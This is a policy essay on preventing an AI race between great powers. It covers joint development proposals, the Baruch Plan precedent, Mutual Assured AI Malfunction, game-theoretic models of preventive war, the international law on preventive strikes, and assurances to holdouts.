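International projects are often slow. When the members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start operating it in about ten years. The members include the United States and China. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research operations to 2034. Much of the delay came from technical problems and from dividing the manufacturing among members, and a project that mainly bought chips could avoid some of that. But AI could change greatly while governments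 negotiated over who would host the data centers.

An exclusive project can also provoke the race that its members want to prevent. If a U.S.-led group held 90% of the world's AI computing power, Chinese leaders would have good reason to see it as a bid for domination, whatever the group promised. An offer to let China join later would reassure them only if they believed it.

### The Baruch Plan

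The United States made an offer of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The committee wanted to spread these plants among many countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, the others would be alerted and would have plants of their own to respond with. AI data centers could follow the same principle, although a departing member can copy a model, which isn't possible with plutonium.

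President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added an enforcement clause under which violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the new controls were working. Acheson thought removing the veto was a mistake, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules.

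The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. The Soviets also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council couldn't adopt it over Soviet opposition, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

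The Baruch Plan failed largely because whoever moved first had to trust the other side to follow. Stalin already had a bomb program and spies inside the American one. If he gave his program an 80% chance of matching the United States, accepting the plan made sense only if he was more than 80% sure that the Americans would later disarm. The U.S. test at Bikini Atoll, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, is unlikely to have reassured him. American leaders also overestimated how long they could stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb.

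An American-led AI project would repeat this mistake if it asked China to stop racing immediately in return for a share later. China would have less reason to accept than Stalin did if it was only six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated. But the Baruch Plan is limited evidence against joint control in general, because historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. Chinese leaders who feared losing control of their own AI would also have a reason to cooperate that Stalin lacked, since he wasn't worried about losing control of a Soviet bomb.

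### Redirecting rivals toward defense

Drexler's alternative leaves every great power in charge of its own AI. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes that rivals keep competing for now but prepare to switch, late in the race, to building defensive systems they can verify. Experts on both sides would work out the plans in advance and discuss them informally, so governments could act quickly once the dangers of racing became hard to ignore. AI could help design inspections and find terms acceptable to both sides. They wouldn't have to trust any particular AI system, because they could compare the advice of several with different biases.

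Drexler contrasts this with arms treaties that only try to stop a race. Under joint development, arms manufacturers, intelligence agencies and military laboratories would get larger roles, and much of what they had built for offense would still be useful. They would have less reason to resist than under a treaty that shut them down.

This approach does nothing to keep a coalition's AI ahead of a holdout's. The coalition's members would instead have to outbuild the holdout's weapons. They would be less tempted to free-ride, because a country's missile defenses mostly protect that country. A member that leaves takes no shared models with it, but it keeps its own AI and its factories, which it could convert back to making weapons.

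Drexler's timing is harder to defend. His argument relies on nobody being confident of winning, but a leader may become more confident as the race goes on. He acknowledges that if one power became sure of winning, a rival might see a strike as its only escape. The switch therefore has to happen while the outcome still looks uncertain, and neither side can know when that period will end.

### Warnings and threats

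A rival may refuse to switch even if it would benefit. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* proposes putting pressure on it. He thinks states reject mutual security partly because they don't realize that strong defenses are feasible, partly because their institutions exist to win conflicts, and partly because they fear that the other side will exploit any concession. Unlike ordinary coercion, which demands a concession, coercive cooperation pushes a rival toward an arrangement that leaves both sides better off. Some people in the rival's government probably want that arrangement already, so Drexler advises against open confrontation, which could turn them against it. He would welcome the same pressure from the other side.

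Much of this pressure would consist of what the economist Thomas Schelling called warnings. A country giving a warning tells a rival what it would do anyway if the rival took a certain step, whereas a country making a threat commits itself to a punishment it would rather not carry out. Drexler's notes give the example of a country warning that it will defend its homeland, which everyone believes because it obviously would. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons is much less believable, since keeping it could destroy the country that made it.

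Suppose a coalition says it will end trade with a holdout that keeps racing, and would lose 20 units of value by doing so. If it values the resulting delay to the holdout's AI at 12, the statement is a threat, because the coalition would do better to keep trading even if the holdout races anyway. If it values the delay at 30, the same statement is a warning, because ending trade would then be in its interest. The holdout can't observe that value directly, so it may dismiss a warning as a bluff. Drexler hopes that detailed public analysis of the danger would make such warnings easier to believe.

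He also argues that a state that understands mutual security and still rejects it shows that it may be hostile, so a military buildup in response would be natural and not a punishment. But the rival might see the buildup as proof that the coalition had wanted domination from the start and had offered terms it expected the rival to refuse. Jervis's problem of telling offense from defense therefore applies to the pressure as well as to the weapons.

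### Monitored development with several enforcers

A 2026 proposal combines joint development with coercive cooperation. It would gather most of the world's frontier AI chips at a few monitored sites far from cities, under an international organization with the sole right to develop the most advanced models. The organization could use them only for limited purposes, mainly safety research and defense. Members would run the models for approved uses and share the resulting technologies. As trust grew, quotas would divide the computing power by population and need, so the countries that had led the race wouldn't keep most of it.

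To avoid slow decisions, the organization would copy the European Coal and Steel Community, whose strong executive controlled heavy industry in France, West Germany and other European countries. It began operating in 1952, only about two years after France proposed it. But its members weren't giving up their best hope of military superiority, and the two largest didn't have nuclear weapons pointed at each other.

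The organization could first deny a violator access to its best models and eventually cut off the violator's computing power. Member governments would also control switches that could turn chips off remotely. About 30% of them acting together could use those switches against a violator or the organization itself, without the organization's consent. In an extreme case, a state with the means could destroy a data center on its own.

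The 30% rule makes false alarms much less likely than in the unilateralist's curse. With 20 members who each had a 16% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one, requiring six to act would cut the chance of a mistaken shutdown from 97% to about 9%. A dangerous project could survive only if at least 15 members refused to act. These figures assume that members err independently, but false intelligence shared among allies would undermine that assumption.

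If any member may strike alone, one member's mistake could again trigger the most dangerous measure. If five members had suitable missiles and the same 16% error rate, the chance that at least one wrongly thought a strike was justified would be 58%. Fear of retaliation would stop most of them from striking, but it would also weaken the deterrent when the danger was real.

If the leading AI powers joined, this organization would have far more computing power than any holdout. Countries that couldn't get comparable models elsewhere would do better to join than to free-ride. The switches would also make leaving harder, since they could disable chips that a departing member kept on its territory. But they couldn't stop anyone from running a copied model on undeclared chips. Secret research would also become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

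The harder task is getting the leading powers to join. Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom and other European countries would start the coalition and strengthen their nuclear deterrents. They would then announce deliberately vague limits on AI projects outside the common framework, including American ones, and respond to violations with economic measures before considering sabotage or force. The proposal presents these announcements as warnings. By Schelling's test, a French statement about striking American data centers is a warning only if France would prefer a conflict with a nuclear superpower to letting the project continue. Otherwise it is a threat, which Washington might not believe.

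The author isn't sure that the strategy would do more good than harm. A coalition that gained a large lead might stop trying to include its rivals and instead use the lead against them, which could push China or others to escalate. As a fallback, the author would accept a project led by the United States and other democracies, provided it paused when AI began automating AI research.

### U.S.-China talks in December 2026

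The United States and China are discussing something far more modest than joint development. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, they agreed to another exchange in November and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September session, and that the two sides confirmed the next one for November 27. No confirmation has emerged that it took place.

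Bessent also expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two sides have so far agreed to the incident channel only in principle, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes its scope and operation as unclear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

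Trump and Xi agreed at their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Drexler's approach depends on that kind of verification.

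Neither government has shown any sign of wanting to share its models or give up the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on rented chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to "any form of globalist regulation" would rule out MAGIC or an organization with power over American data centers. Chris McGuire, a former U.S. National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

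Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs and the trade truce still to be decided. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such rules on its own companies without giving the other any control over its AI.

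## The temptation to strike the holdout first

If a holdout refuses both a share of the gains and a place in a joint project, the coalition may consider attacking its data centers or chip plants. An attack would be easiest while the holdout was still weak. A coalition that was ahead but expected to lose its lead could therefore be tempted to start a war, even if it preferred a peaceful settlement.

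### Why a declining coalition might attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they might fight anyway. A state that grows stronger can demand better terms later, and it can't credibly promise not to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Neither side has to misjudge the other's strength or motives for this to happen.

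A simple version of his model shows how small a decline can be enough. Suppose the coalition and the holdout divide something worth 1 in each period, such as control over how the world uses advanced AI. The coalition would win a war now with probability p, but from next period on that probability would fall to p′. The winner keeps everything, and a war costs the coalition c per period. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit next period.

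Fighting now is worth

(p − c) / (1 − d)

If the coalition waits, the most the holdout can offer it this period is everything, which is worth 1. After that, the holdout takes as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the coalition with p′ − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p′ − c) / (1 − d)

The coalition strikes if fighting is worth more, which simplifies to

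p − d·p′ > (1 − d)(1 + c)

With p = 0.9, d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the right side is 0.12. If the coalition's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.87, the left side is 0.117, so the coalition waits. If its chance is about to fall to 0.85, the left side is 0.135, so the coalition goes to war to avoid a decline of five percentage points.

That result depends on the holdout setting the terms once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes a version in which the declining side makes the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. The table shows, for each version, how far the coalition's chance of winning can fall from 90% before the coalition prefers to strike. The figures for Powell's version assume that war destroys 20% of what the winner gets.

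| Discount factor | Holdout sets the terms | Coalition sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.9 | 86.7% | 61.1% |
| 0.99 | 89.7% | 64.6% |

A coalition that expected to keep its bargaining power could tolerate a much larger decline. Patience makes war more likely in both versions, because a patient coalition cares more about the many periods in which it would be weaker.

The speed of the decline matters too. If the holdout set the terms and d were 0.9, the coalition would fight to prevent a sudden fall from 0.9 to 0.85. It would accept a larger fall, to 0.77, if it were spread over four periods (through 0.87, 0.84 and 0.81), but the holdout would have to let it keep more than 90% of the stakes in each of those periods. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Rapidly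 self-improving AI could cause such a shift, so an agreement that only slowed development would also weaken the temptation to strike.

A first-strike advantage can create the same problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peace is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If a surprise cyberattack raised that chance from 40% to 70%, peace would be unstable whenever the combined costs were below 30% of the stakes. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

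*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. But a state usually has to choose to build a dangerous technology. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, summarizes work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued that a credible threat of attack can stop a state from starting such a project if others would see it. War becomes likely when others might not detect the project. A holdout may then gamble on secrecy, and the coalition may attack a project that doesn't exist.

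### What a cautious coalition has to fear

A risk-averse coalition fears both the holdout's success and escalation to war, so caution can favor either striking first or refraining.

Suppose the coalition sees a 30% chance that the holdout will cause a catastrophe. A strike would halve that chance to 15%, but it might start an equally bad war. Assuming the two disasters can't both happen, striking lowers the total risk to 25% if the chance of war is 10%, but raises it to 35% if the chance of war is 20%. The coalition should strike only if it puts the chance of war below 15%.

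Risk aversion makes no difference to that choice because both disasters are equally bad, but it matters when one is worse. In the table, the coalition starts with 100 units of resources, and a strike again cuts the holdout's chance of success from 30% to 15%. The last two columns give the highest chance of war at which striking is worthwhile.

| What each outcome leaves the coalition | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility |
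|---|---|---|
| The holdout's success leaves 1, war leaves 50 | 30% | Any chance |
| The holdout's success leaves 50, war leaves 1 | 8% | 2% |

Risk aversion makes the coalition far more willing to fight if it believes the holdout will probably destroy nearly everything, but leads it to accept a loss to avoid a ruinous war if it expects to lose only half its influence. Equally cautious members could therefore disagree about a strike because some fear extinction and others fear domination.

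### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using the threat of attack to prevent a race comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it works in four steps:

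1. A state sees that a rival is close to building superintelligence.
2. It decides that its survival is at risk whatever happens. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else.
3. The state therefore prepares to disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centers.
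4. The rival expects this and doesn't try to build superintelligence.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM is a standing threat of preventive attack, meant to stop a project before it succeeds. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the sequence of responses clear in advance, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections.

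They think states will behave this way even without an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and points to earlier operations against nuclear programs. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the United States used them against North Korea's. These operations show that governments are willing to sabotage a feared technology, but not that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, since Iran and North Korea continued their programs.

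Sabotage that might fail could still deter a racer that had a good alternative. In the example based on Drexler's thousandfold growth, a risk-neutral actor that trusted the coalition to give it half preferred sharing if its chance of winning was below about 56%, so a 44% chance of sabotage would deter it even if its project would otherwise certainly succeed. Under the same conditions, an 8% chance would deter the logarithmic actor. But if the actor expected to get nothing by stopping, even a 90% chance of sabotage would leave it with some reason to try.

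### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

MAIM requires each side to see what the other is doing. In a 2025 article, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips and electricity use are poor guides to a project's progress, because an algorithmic breakthrough may leave no trace. Poor information would also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose one in ten large foreign projects is a real attempt at superintelligence, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of those and 20% of the others. Only 31% of the flagged projects would be real attempts.

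In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja responded to critics that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that spies and hackers can learn a great deal about a large AI project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), partly supports this. It argues that if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice an American project and respond. An unexpected leap in capability could catch China off guard, but IAPS would find that surprising given how steady progress has been.

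States would also have to know which actions would provoke an attack. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the U.S. government, discusses this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An explicit red line makes a threat more credible, but it also lets a rival know how far it can safely go. A vague threat might make the rival more cautious. Leaders dislike binding themselves, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

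Hendrycks and colleagues would focus on AI that does AI research without human help, because that could produce superintelligence very quickly. This is a sensible place for a red line, but a company could approach it by giving AI a little more of the work each month, and a government that waited until no human researchers were left might act too late.

A racer could also make its project harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missiles as a last resort, so better security could rule out their safer options before it ruled out missiles.

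Dispersing a project protects it only if its parts can work separately. Suppose a holdout has ten data centers, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of disabling each. If any one of them could finish the project alone, the attacker would have to disable all ten, and the chance of that is about 35%. If the project needed all ten, disabling one would be enough, and the attacker would almost certainly succeed. Research that let developers train a model across many loosely connected sites would therefore make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) less reliable.

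The threat of retaliation doesn't always discourage a first attack. According to Mueller, a state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange in which each side destroyed the other's leading project, because the leader would lose more. He compares this to trading a rook for a queen, citing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on MAIM. If the coalition attacked the holdout's best project, it would invite attacks on its own.

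A secret attack makes retaliation harder, since the victim may not know whom to punish. But sabotage that looks like an ordinary malfunction can't deter anyone from trying again. To deter future projects, the attacker has to let the victim suspect sabotage, which risks retaliation.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of attack between great powers over AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Resilience is a good answer to a holdout that seeks an advantage, but a weak one to a holdout that might lose control of a superintelligence, because the coalition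 might not survive that.

### How far AI would shift the balance

The case for striking depends on how badly the coalition's position would deteriorate if it waited. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would change one nuclear power's position against another very much, because it is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a perfect defense against them. A disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it realistically. The target could move its weapons, add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or hide warheads inside the attacker's country.

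If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed coalition could let a holdout reach superintelligence first and still deter an invasion. His example is North Korea, which is far poorer and weaker than the United States but can deter an attempt to overthrow its government. He concludes that fear of another country winning the race doesn't justify a pre-emptive attack. IAPS also thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

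This reassurance has two limits. Nuclear weapons can't deter an accident, so Fearon's argument doesn't help a coalition that mainly fears an uncontrolled AI, and he says he has no considered view on that danger. Leaders may also disagree with him about the technology. Mueller stresses that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to neutralize their nuclear weapons could be as dangerous as a true one. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential.

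*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the same complacency could lead them to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

The first country to build advanced AI may have more reason to attack than its rivals do. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. A coalition that built superintelligence first would face the same temptation. It could call an attack on every other project containment even if its real aim was to stay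 in charge.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence because it could provoke a preventive war. A government that races typically assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that its rivals understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that shares these assumptions has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds.

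In the model of preventive war, suppose a rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 5% chance after the racer builds superintelligence. If the discount factor d is 0.9 and war costs the rival 0.2 per period, the rival could not gain by fighting from the next period on, so the racer could then take everything. Waiting would give the rival at most everything in the current period, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth (0.5 − 0.2)/0.1, or 3. The rival would attack at any cost of war below 0.4 per period.

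Racing could fail in two other ways. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would be hard for its developers to control, especially if they were rushing. And if they did control it, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would stop if it were confident that the others would too.

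The argument is strongest when equals race openly. It is weaker if the racer can work in secret or if its rival would suffer too much in a war. The rival could easily lose more than 0.4 per period in a nuclear exchange, and would then do better to wait. The argument also gives a coalition a reason to make its own project visibly limited, since a rival can't easily tell a project meant for containment from one meant for domination.

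### Strikes on nuclear programs

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. After 1945, some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that a realistic United States would destroy a country's nuclear facilities before they became a threat, unless that country was a firm ally. The government never took his advice. It had few bombs in the first years, didn't know exactly where Soviet scientists were working, and expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war broke out.

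The temptation lasted after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, Americans might have to ask whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate motive for war, the cost of staying armed. Suppose deterring a holdout costs the coalition 0.35 per period forever, leaving it with 0.65. With the earlier values, fighting now would be worth 0.7 per period, so the coalition would prefer war even if deterrence worked perfectly. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

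The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear program. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the following month. The United States deterred both countries for decades afterward, although it couldn't have known that deterrence would hold.

Israel was more willing to attack. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Supporters argue that the attack deprived Saddam Hussein of a source of plutonium and that he might otherwise have had a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counters that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq's weapons effort had been drifting before the attack. Afterward, Saddam began a larger secret program to enrich uranium, which by some estimates grew from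 about 400 people to 7,000.

Both sides may be partly right, since the strike could have closed one route to a bomb while making Saddam more determined to find another. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 had a clearer result, because Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

The attacks on Iran show how hard it is to judge whether a preventive strike has worked. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities and scientists in June 2025, and the United States then bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved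 before the bombing. Iran then suspended its cooperation with them. The United States and Israel attacked again on a larger scale in February 2026, so neither government considered the first strikes sufficient.

An attack on an AI project would probably have a less lasting effect. Bombing can destroy chips, but a holdout may keep copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers will remember what they learned. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for the loss of half its chips in about seven and a half months, and of 90% in about two years. At the slower rate of 1.7 times a year, a 90% loss would take more than four years to make up. A strike would therefore delay the holdout most if the coalition also stopped it from replacing its chips and cut it off from other researchers.

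### How the threat changes the holdout

A holdout that expects an attack has good reason to hide its AI project. It might divide its chips among smaller sites, put data centers underground or disguise AI research as ordinary business. The coalition would then know less about the project and might assume the worst. These precautions could also make the holdout look guilty even if it only wanted to protect a commercial project.

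The holdout also has reason to hurry. Suppose its project needs 12 months to finish safely and faces a 5% chance of attack each month. It has a 54% chance of finishing without an attack. If it skips safety work and finishes in six months, that chance rises to 74%. If the holdout considers an accident no worse than an attack, the shorter schedule is better as long as rushing adds less than about a 26% chance of an accident. A threat of attack meant to prevent a disaster could therefore make one more likely by leading the holdout to skip safety work.

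Fear of attack could also keep a country out of the coalition. If it distrusted the members, it might see the register of chip clusters in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement as a list of targets. This distrust can continue after an attack, as it did when Iran restricted inspectors after the 2025 strikes. If a holdout did the same, the coalition would lose much of the information it needed to judge whether another attack was necessary.

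These effects differ among holdouts. A small importer might be unable to hide or speed up its project enough to escape a strike, so a threat could work against it. A nuclear-armed great power could respond by putting its missiles on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely. The leaders of a hidden project in a member state would already be taking precautions, and might decide that confessing was as dangerous as continuing.

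### The law on preventive force

International law makes it hard to justify a preventive strike. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Its main exceptions are self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and action authorized by the Security Council. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. They often cite the U.S. statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid on the ship *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

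Striking a data center because it might produce a dangerous AI next year doesn't meet Webster's test. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. In 2004, a UN panel on new security threats concluded that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak. After bombing Iran in 2025, the United States told the council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel, but many legal scholars rejected that claim.

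Some governments and lawyers want to define imminence more broadly, because waiting for certainty could be fatal when an attack might come without warning. This argument has some force for superintelligence, because if an AI could escape human control within days, the last chance to stop it might come before anyone had decided to attack. But a rule that let a state bomb any project it considered dangerous would also let a holdout bomb the coalition's own projects.

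The Security Council could authorize a strike, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto one. The council is therefore most useful against a small state without a powerful protector. A coalition could also write enforcement measures into a treaty, as MIRI proposes, and members might consent in advance to inspections or even the destruction of forbidden equipment. The treaty couldn't remove the rights of a country that never joined, and a member might withdraw its consent before an attack.

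Sabotage may be unlawful even if it avoids bombs. Many lawyers would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it caused damage comparable to that of a bombing, and a less destructive operation might still violate the target's sovereignty. In a war, attackers must also distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid excessive harm to civilians. A data center that trains a dangerous model might also serve hospitals.

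### Assurances to the holdout

For a threat to work, the coalition also has to convince the holdout that stopping will keep it safe. If the holdout expects an attack either way, it has no reason to comply. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

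A clear standard would help because a holdout can comply with a limit on training runs or AI-led research, but not with a demand to stop being a potential rival. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a strike driven by general fear of a rival's progress from a threat to enforce well-defined safety and security standards. The coalition could make its standard more credible by applying it to its own members and letting the holdout's inspectors check their compliance.

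The benefits should also continue only while both sides comply. Suppose the coalition would gain 5 by breaking its promise and would then lose cooperation worth 1 in every later period. If the discount factor d is 0.9, that future cooperation is worth 9 and the coalition keeps its promise, but if d is 0.8, it is worth only 4 and the coalition cheats. A coalition that obtained a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need the cooperation, and the promise would then not restrain it when the holdout most needed protection.

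*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this problem for the United States. If rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, making a credible promise of restraint would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, measures to show restraint might reassure them enough to avert a preventive war. Assurance doesn't have to remove every suspicion. In the model of preventive war, raising the coalition's expected chance of winning next period from 0.85 to 0.87 was enough to change its decision.

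The holdout can offer assurances too. Fearon observes that a rising state may have an incentive to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains after one of them acquired territory. A holdout could move some of its chips to a neutral country, accept limits on how fast it added more, or let the coalition hold switches that could disable its chips. But if it gave up too much, the coalition could exploit its weakness, so both sides would have to make concessions in small steps that each could verify.

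Mueller mentions deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack as a possible way to reassure rivals. A rival that could still disable a project later would have less reason to do so now. This would be hard to do in the United States, where private companies own many large data centers, and it would conflict with protecting them from thieves and terrorists. According to Mueller, governments also judge one another more by actions than by words, and reputations change slowly. A coalition that wanted a holdout to believe its assurances would therefore have to begin showing restraint well before it had the power to strike.
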